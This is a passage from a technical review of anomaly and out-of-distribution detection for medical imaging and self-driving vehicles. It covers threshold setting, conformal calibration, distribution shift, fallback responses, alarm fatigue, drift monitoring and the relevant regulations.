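| Lee: median reading time, emergencies | 29 s | 30 s |

Finck and colleagues found that both experienced and inexperienced readers missed fewer findings with the detector. Most of the time saved was on normal scans, where mean reading time fell from 60 to 46 seconds. Reading time did not fall significantly for the 20 of 40 normal scans that the detector labelled inconclusive.

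The detector made no mistakes on the other 60 scans, so we don't know how radiologists respond when it is wrong. They might trust a false "normal" label and look less carefully. A perfect result on 40 diseased scans is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7%. All the scans came from one scanner, as did the 61 others that the developers had used to set the thresholds. Four authors worked for the company deepC. The gains are promising, but they were achieved with a well-adjusted detector under favourable conditions.

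Lee and colleagues tested their detector in conditions closer to ordinary practice, and it made many more mistakes. It missed 44 of the 197 emergencies (22%) and falsely flagged 305 of the 1,598 other scans, so only a third of its alarms were real. The missed emergencies waited longer than they would have without the detector, because other scans moved ahead of them. A lower threshold, which had caught every emergency in the tuning data, would have caught 96% at the second hospital but flagged more than half of the non-emergencies.

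The waiting times are counted from when a radiologist started a batch, so they do not measure how long patients waited in the hospital. Moving a scan within a batch of 23 can save only a few minutes. The benefit could be larger where scans wait for days. Lee and colleagues cite a supervised model, trained on labelled examples of disease, that reduced the mean reporting time for abnormal head MRI scans from 28 days to 14 in one hospital network and from 9 days to 5 in another.

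Lee and colleagues judged the simulation by three measures of time, so it does not show whether radiologists made fewer mistakes. Because both studies used stored scans, neither could measure whether patients recovered better. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described above measure how well detectors separate groups of images and, in some cases, how accurate the main model is, but they do not test how clinicians respond to an alarm.

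### Do higher scores mean sicker patients?

Sorting patients by anomaly score assumes that a higher score means a more urgent case. Liu and colleagues warn against this, because scores measure differences in images or features and do not inherently reflect a lesion's severity or whether it needs treatment.

The usual accuracy measures cannot test the assumption that more severe anomalies receive higher scores. Suppose healthy scans score 1, scans with a harmless cyst score 9 and scans with a dangerous bleed score 5. The AUROC for separating healthy from abnormal scans is a perfect 1, but a queue sorted from highest score to lowest puts the cysts before the bleeds. *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (2024) introduces MAD-Bench, a benchmark that sorts anomalies into severity levels and separately tests whether scores rise with severity. It covers medical images and industrial inspection,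 and also examines the effect of anomaly size.

Finck and colleagues score a scan by the share of the brain's volume that looks unusual. This is a likely source of error because a larger abnormality isn't always more dangerous. In a brain of 1,300 millilitres, a harmless 26-millilitre cyst would score 0.02 if the detector flagged all of it. A 1.3-millilitre bleed in the brainstem, which controls breathing, would score only 0.001 but could be far more dangerous. Lee and colleagues report the related problem that their detector can mistake cysts and old, already treated strokes for emergencies.

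Even so, their results show that a score can partly follow urgency. The AUROC was 0.95 for immediately life-threatening cases and 0.87 for all emergencies. If both figures use the same non-emergency scans, the AUROC for the less urgent emergencies was about 0.82. The life-threatening cases also moved further forward in the queue. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the skull leaves little room, so a large abnormality in the brain is often urgent. That reason does not apply to a mole or a small tumour in the lung.

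Liu and colleagues' warning is therefore right as a general rule, but scores may sometimes reflect severity. A hospital that wants to rank patients by score would need to test the ranking on cases that clinicians have graded for urgency. Calibration, which Liu and colleagues suggest as part of the solution, would not be enough by itself, because a harmless cyst can be as certain to be abnormal as a bleed.

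## What happens after an alarm: thresholds, fallback and rules

An anomaly score has no effect until a developer sets a threshold and decides what the system will do when a score exceeds it. Developers with too few labelled anomalies to choose a threshold can decide how many false alarms they will accept and set the threshold from normal data alone.

### Setting a threshold from normal driving

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, took this approach with SelfOracle, a monitor for networks that steer a simulated car. An autoencoder learns to rebuild camera images from normal driving. The anomaly score e is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Scores for normal images have a long tail of high values, so SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to them:

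f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−β·e) / Γ(α).

The shape α controls how skewed the curve is, β stretches or squeezes it, and Γ(α) makes the total probability equal 1. If F(e) is the share of normal scores up to e, and ε is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε).

In one of their examples, α is 15. The threshold is then 1.46 times the average normal score for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 1.70 times for 1%. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would put the 1% threshold at 1.60 times the average. About 2% of scores from the gamma distribution exceed that value, so using the bell curve would roughly double the false alarms.

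SelfOracle also averages the scores of several successive frames, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. Stocco and colleagues tested it in 72 simulations with three steering networks and three tracks. They added rain, snow, fog or darkness that was absent from the networks' training data, and checked whether an alarm came several seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

| Rebuilding model | Target false-alarm rate | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions | Failures predicted |
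|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 72% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Model using several frames | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 10% |

In normal conditions, the false-alarm rates were near or below their targets. The model that used several frames raised no false alarms in these conditions, but it missed nine in ten failures. Setting a threshold from normal data limits false alarms, but the number of missed anomalies depends on how well the score separates anomalies from normal data.

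The percentages refer to windows of about three seconds. A rate of 4.6% therefore means roughly one false alarm a minute, and 0.2% means one every 25 minutes. In the changed conditions, even the stricter threshold gave about one false alarm a minute.

### A false-alarm bound without a fitted curve

Conformal methods avoid having to choose a distribution. They compare each new score directly with the scores of a calibration set, a collection of normal images that the developer kept out of training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the calculation. For scores that are higher when an image is more unusual, it is

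p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration images. The detector raises an alarm when p(x) is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration images and a rate of 1%, a new image triggers an alarm if at most nine calibration images score as high.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that a new normal image could just as well have been one of the calibration images. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This holds for any scoring method and any distribution of scores. Lower rates need more calibration images, with at least 99 for a rate of 1% and at least 35,999 for a rate of one in 36,000.

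The bound does not make the score better at finding anomalies. A detector that gave every image a random score would meet a 1% false-alarm bound and catch only 1% of anomalies. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that developers still need a score suited to the outliers they expect.

The basic bound is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a hospital has only one. If many hospitals each calibrated on 99 scans for a 1% rate, about one in 20 would end up with a true false-alarm rate above 3% by chance. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that holds with high probability for the particular set in use, and *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives a similar guarantee. The stricter version requires a higher threshold, so the detector would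 miss more anomalies. To be 95% sure of staying below 1% with 999 images, a developer would have to use the fifth-highest calibration score instead of the tenth.

Video creates another difficulty because neighbouring frames are not exchangeable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a robotics paper, calibrates on whole trajectories instead. A vehicle developer could similarly record the highest score from each of 99 ordinary journeys and set the threshold at the highest of those. A new journey of the same kind would then have at most a 1% chance of any false alarm. This guarantee is more useful than a rate per frame, but 99 journeys take much longer to record than 99 images.

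### A new city or a new scanner

The bound no longer applies when a car moves to another city, where paving, road markings and light differ and ordinary streets may score higher than the calibration images. Rain and fog had the same effect on SelfOracle, raising its false-alarm rates to two to five times the target.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest medical test. It uses a different form of conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible diagnoses for each prostate biopsy and limits how often the set leaves out the correct one. If the set contains both "benign" and "cancer", the system sends the biopsy to a pathologist. On 794 biopsies from the laboratory and scanners used in training, this error rate stayed within its limit.

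They then trained the system on images from one scanner and tested it on 449 slides digitised with another. They had images of the same slides from both scanners, so only the scanner changed. On the new scanner, the error rate exceeded the limit at every setting. A statistical test needed 49 slides to detect the difference. When the laboratory changed as well, 10 or 12 slides were enough.

Recalibration can restore a conformal guarantee that fails at a new clinic. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to find tumours in lymph-node slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others. The guarantee failed at the new clinics but held again after they recalibrated on 1,000 images from there. It also failed when they kept the clinics the same and changed only the proportions of healthy and diseased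 images. A hospital that sees more cancer than the developer's hospital could therefore lose the guarantee without changing any equipment.

A guarantee can hold overall and still fail for a subgroup. On photographs of seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the guarantee held overall but not for melanoma, the most dangerous condition. Results on harmless moles, which were more common, offset the shortfall.

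*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested prediction sets for kidney disease, using patient records instead of images. The sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 97% of patients similar to those used for calibration, but for only 22% in another population. The paper suggests using such a drop as a warning that a model is outside its valid range, but a hospital can measure the drop only if it knows the right answers for some of its own patients.

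*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-network analysis, proposes weighting the calibration data to resemble the new site:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

If people over 70 supplied 10% of the calibration scans but make up 40% of patients at the new hospital, each of their scans gets a weight of 4 and every other scan a weight of about 0.67. Weighting cannot replace missing data. If the calibration set has no scans from a certain type of scanner, we cannot learn how normal images from that scanner will score by reweighting the other scans.

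For an anomaly detector, local recalibration needs only normal images, but someone has to check that they are normal. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the highest 1% of scores. If 2% of the supposedly healthy scans contain a missed lesion, the scores of those scans may determine the threshold. Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate but not the share of lesions the detector finds.

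### A vehicle has seconds to respond

An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may make its network uncertain, although the colour is irrelevant to the task. Stopping under every black ceiling would make the robot useless without making it any safer.

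Their review also distinguishes inputs outside a system's operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for) from inputs inside that domain that the network hasn't learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it even if the network never learned that sign. The car should not be driving itself where Chinese signs are used. When it meets the rare European sign, it needs to respond safely right away, and the developer needs to improve the network later.

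The possible responses differ in how much the detector must know and how much time they take.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down gently | Distant or uncertain object, worsening fog | Too little braking if the object is close |
| Steer around it | Object with a known position and a clear path beside it | Hitting something else or leaving the road |
| Brake hard | Solid object close ahead | A collision from behind |
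| Ask a person to take over | Conditions that worsen gradually | The person needs time to understand the situation |

SelfOracle gives only one score for the whole image, so it cannot support steering. Asking the driver to take over is too slow for sudden hazards. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts its own controlled stop. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in that time, so it has to brake or steer by itself if there is a crate 100 metres ahead.

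A false alarm can cause a crash if the car responds by braking hard, so Stocco and colleagues are too optimistic when they describe false alarms as uncomfortable but not dangerous. At 100 km/h, a car following one second behind has a gap of 28 metres. If both cars brake equally hard but the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the following car needs a gap of 42 metres and will hit the car in front. In 2024 US regulators opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind.

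Slowing gently is often a better response to a doubtful alarm than an emergency stop. Slowing from 100 to 70 km/h roughly halves the braking distance, from 48 to 24 metres on a dry road, and leaves more time for the sensors to collect data on the object. The car can brake harder if later frames confirm the alarm. This is a reason to use at least two thresholds, a low one for slowing and a high one for an emergency stop.

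Researchers have also begun to automate the choice of response. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to suggest fallback goals and then plans a path to one of them, avoiding situations close to known failures. Such a planner has to finish before the vehicle reaches the hazard, but they found in their review that very few papers on OOD detection report running times, and even fewer report worst-case running times.

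Stocco and colleagues left SelfOracle's automatic response to an alarm for future work, so the 77% in their study refers to failures predicted, not crashes avoided.

### A scan can wait, but clinicians have limited time

Referring scans to a clinician can work well when the detector selects the right cases. Without conformal prediction, Olsson and colleagues' system made 14 errors in detecting cancer on the 794 biopsies from the familiar laboratory. With conformal prediction, it made one error and referred 175 biopsies (22%) to a pathologist. On 179 biopsies with rare or misleading tissue, conformal prediction reduced errors from 44 to three, but the system referred 80% of the cases.

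The comparison favors the conformal system because it doesn't count any mistakes that pathologists might make on the referred biopsies. The extra safety also means more work for pathologists. A laboratory with 1,000 biopsies a day would have to review about 220 of them, and many more if a new scanner made ordinary slides look unfamiliar.

In binary tasks, a system can meet its guarantee without saving any work. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a system that meets a 90% guarantee by answering "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and giving one answer, the wrong one, for each of the other 10%.

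Too many false alarms can also change how people respond to true ones, and Hodge and colleagues warn that they cause operators to distrust a system. Hospitals already have this problem with bedside monitors. *Alarm Fatigue* (Sendelbach and Funk, 2013) reports that research has found 72% to 99% of clinical alarms to be false, and that staff exposed to so many alarms become less sensitive to them.

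People can also trust a system too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82% and 46%.

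Neither of these studies tested an anomaly detector, so the size of the effects may differ. An alarm from a guard gives the clinician a reason to doubt the diagnosis, which should reduce overreliance on it. The greater risk may be in cases without an alarm, if clinicians take its absence as confirmation that the diagnosis is right. Hospitals could test this by including wrong diagnoses without alarms in a reader study.

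### CHILD asks a physician about a few cases

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, use a small amount of physician review to improve the detector while it is running. Images arrive one at a time, and physicians can review at most 5% of them. The system never retrains the network. It works in three steps:

1. It looks at all the scores so far and finds the boundary that best splits them into a low and a high group.
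2. If a new image falls just on the familiar side of this boundary, it asks a physician for a diagnosis, as long as the budget allows. Ye and colleagues chose this side because they consider an unfamiliar disease accepted as familiar to be the most dangerous error.
3. It stores the image's features with the answer, "familiar" or "unfamiliar", and uses them to correct the scores of later images.

In their notation, a high score means familiar. The corrected score is

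s′ = s + 0.08 · (δ + H).

Here δ is the new image's similarity to the closest confirmed familiar image minus its similarity to the closest confirmed unfamiliar one. If the larger similarity is at least 0.8, H is +1 when the familiar image is closer and −1 when the unfamiliar one is. Otherwise H is 0. If the similarities are 0.70 to the familiar image and 0.90 to the unfamiliar one, δ is −0.20 and H is −1, so the score falls by 0.096. If they are 0.55 and 0.75, δ is the same but H is 0, so the score falls by only 0.016.

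Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on two collections of skin images and two of tissue slides, together with an existing detector called OODD. The table gives the AUROC. The middle column comes from a version that picked images for review at random but corrected later scores in the same way.

| Images | OODD alone | Random reviews | CHILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, 4 familiar conditions | 0.714 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
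| Skin, 40 familiar conditions | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.762 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.837 | 0.949 | 0.940 |
| Breast tissue | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.751 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.814 | 0.819 |

Reviewing 5% of images clearly helped, but carefully choosing which ones to review added little to the average. Most of the improvement came from having correct labels and applying them firmly to similar images. When the system guessed the labels itself, the average was only 0.761. On the images with four familiar skin conditions, most of the benefit appeared after physicians reviewed about 1%.

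Random review can also find diseases that the detector accepts with high confidence, which CHILD misses because it never selects very familiar-looking images for review. A hospital could therefore set aside some of its reviews for random cases.

Average FPR95 fell from 73% to 60%, which is still far too high for safe use by either definition of that measure. The experiments used the benchmark's labels in place of physicians' answers. Real physicians may disagree, answer late or make mistakes, and a wrong answer would stay in the store and affect every similar image that followed.

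### Monitoring the images that arrive

Alarms on single images can miss a gradual change in the images a hospital sends to its model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and their colleagues (Zamzmi, Nelson et al., 2024) adapted a method that factories use to detect drift in a production line, and compared two kinds of chart.

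The simpler chart raises an alarm when a value lies more than three standard deviations (3σ) from the normal mean μ. The other, called CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ − k).

Here x_i is the average score on day i, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often σ/2. The chart raises an alarm when S_i exceeds a limit, commonly 4σ. A matching sum tracks downward changes. If the daily average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum grows by about σ/2 a day and passes the limit on the ninth day. The 3σ chart would take about 44 days on average, because the daily average has only a 2.3% chance of crossing that chart's limit on any given day.

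Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a hospital that received 100 images a day for 60 days. Up to 1% of the images were of the wrong kind in the first month, and a few per cent in the second. For CT slices taken in the wrong direction, CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change, while the 3σ chart flagged only one day, a week into the second month. For images that were not chest X-rays, CUSUM raised an alarm after one or two days. The 3σ chart never raised one on the daily averages, because four odd images among 100 barely change an average, even when each is easy to recognise alone.

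The monitor also detected when children's X-rays were first mixed in with adults', but it raised several false alarms before the change. Some of the children were nearly 18, and their X-rays looked much like an adult's. On single images, the detector correctly passed only 89% of adult X-rays. A hospital that checked each image individually would get about 11 false alarms a day from 100 adult patients.

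The method depends heavily on the features it uses. An autoencoder trained without labels found only about 1% of the wrongly angled CT slices, while networks trained on labelled examples of both correctly and wrongly angled slices found about 98%. The charts' short delays also come from simulations of a sudden change, and a scanner that deteriorates over a year would be a harder test.

An alarm from the chart does not identify the cause. Zamzmi and colleagues propose that a clinical team examine it and decide whether to recalibrate the chart or retrain the model. If the archive is sending CT scans to an X-ray model, the routing needs repair. If the hospital has bought a new scanner, the model may need new calibration data or retraining. If more children are arriving, the hospital must first check whether the model is meant for children.

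Zamzmi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the chart's limits can adapt as the data change. But if the limits update automatically while a scanner slowly fails, its faulty images will eventually be classed as normal. Ye and colleagues similarly object to detectors that adjust themselves during use, because their errors can accumulate. It is safer for a person to approve each new baseline.

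If the detector uses the main-task model's features, retraining that model may also mean that the old threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate, and the developer has to calibrate it again. Hodge and colleagues add that a lasting change in the data may require updating both the description of where the system can operate and its safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe.

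### What the rules require

Most rules for vehicles and medical software require the manufacturer to show that it has controlled the risks, but do not prescribe a method. An anomaly detector can be part of the evidence.

| Rule or standard | Status | Does it require an anomaly detector? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, 2022 | No, it asks for evidence on known and unknown hazardous scenarios |
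| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | No, it asks for a safety argument for the AI components |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding for vehicle approval where countries apply it | Only in part, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Recommendations | No, it asks for risk management and suggests plans for monitoring |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law | No, it requires risk management and surveillance after sale |
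| EU AI Act | Law, with duties phased in | No, it requires risk management, robustness and human oversight |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a camera network has no class for a crate. Rahmani and colleagues explain that the standard aims to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios by finding their "triggering conditions", the circumstances that start the hazardous behaviour. A detector that searches recorded journeys for unusual scenes can help find these conditions even if it never runs in a customer's car. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components over their whole life, including their data and their behaviour in use.

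UN Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a detector. Manufacturers must have a way to detect weather and other conditions that reduce sensor range, and to compensate for them, for example by slowing the car or handing control back to the driver. This requirement covers fog, a covariate shift, but does not oblige the car to recognise that an object belongs to an unknown class. The car must still avoid collisions within the regulation's limits, whatever the object is. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies on a safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use.

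The work by Zamzmi and colleagues is research by staff at the US FDA, not an FDA requirement. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency recommends that manufacturers consider how performance may change after release and plan how to monitor it. Separate guidance explains how manufacturers can get approval in advance for specified changes, including retraining. Without that approval, a significant change to the model may need a new submission.

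The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence and collect experience from devices in use. The AI Act adds duties for medical AI that an outside body must assess, including automatic record-keeping and effective human oversight. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

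A manufacturer that relies on a detector in its safety argument must also justify the detector. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that works 99% of the time can cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. A conformal bound is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but it covers only false alarms on data like the calibration set. The manufacturer would also have to show how many dangerous inputs the detector misses, that the fallback works in the time available, and that someone will notice when the incoming data change.
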